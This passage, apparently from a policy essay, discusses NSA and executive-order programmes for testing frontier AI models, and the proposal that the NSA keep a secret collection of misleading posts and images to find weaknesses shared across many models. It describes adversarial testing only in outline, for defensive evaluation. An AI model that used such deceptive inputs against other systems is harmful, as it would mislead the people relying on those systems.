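*Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says agencies had until 1 August to create a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities. The results determine which models count as "covered frontier models". These tests would not detect the shared weaknesses that matter here, since two models could get very different hacking scores and still misread the same picture of a harbour.

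It is also uncertain how many companies take part. NSA deputy director Tim Kosiba didn't name the participants (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*), and he wouldn't confirm whether any developer had given the agency an unreleased model (Bennet, 2026, *Tim Kosiba*).

Bennet writes that the NSA might use a service on the company's computers, install the model in a government-controlled environment, or use it to test the security of classified networks. A copy on government computers would be the most useful for finding shared weaknesses. Testers could repeat the same attacks on several models without showing the attacks to the vendors, and could search more thoroughly if they had access to the weights.

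DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 8 December, in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, that the NSA was also working with developers against foreign espionage. Some cooperation of the kind in section 701 may therefore be possible without a new law.

Even if every leading developer joined the testing programme, it would leave out much of what agencies use. A ship detector or a small translation model is unlikely to reach the threshold for advanced hacking ability, and tests before release don't cover old versions already on sealed networks. The NSA could fill part of this gap by keeping a secret collection of misleading posts and pictures and using it to test each new model, each old one still in service, and the specialised tools. Any input that defeated several of them would expose a shared weakness, whichever companies had sold them.
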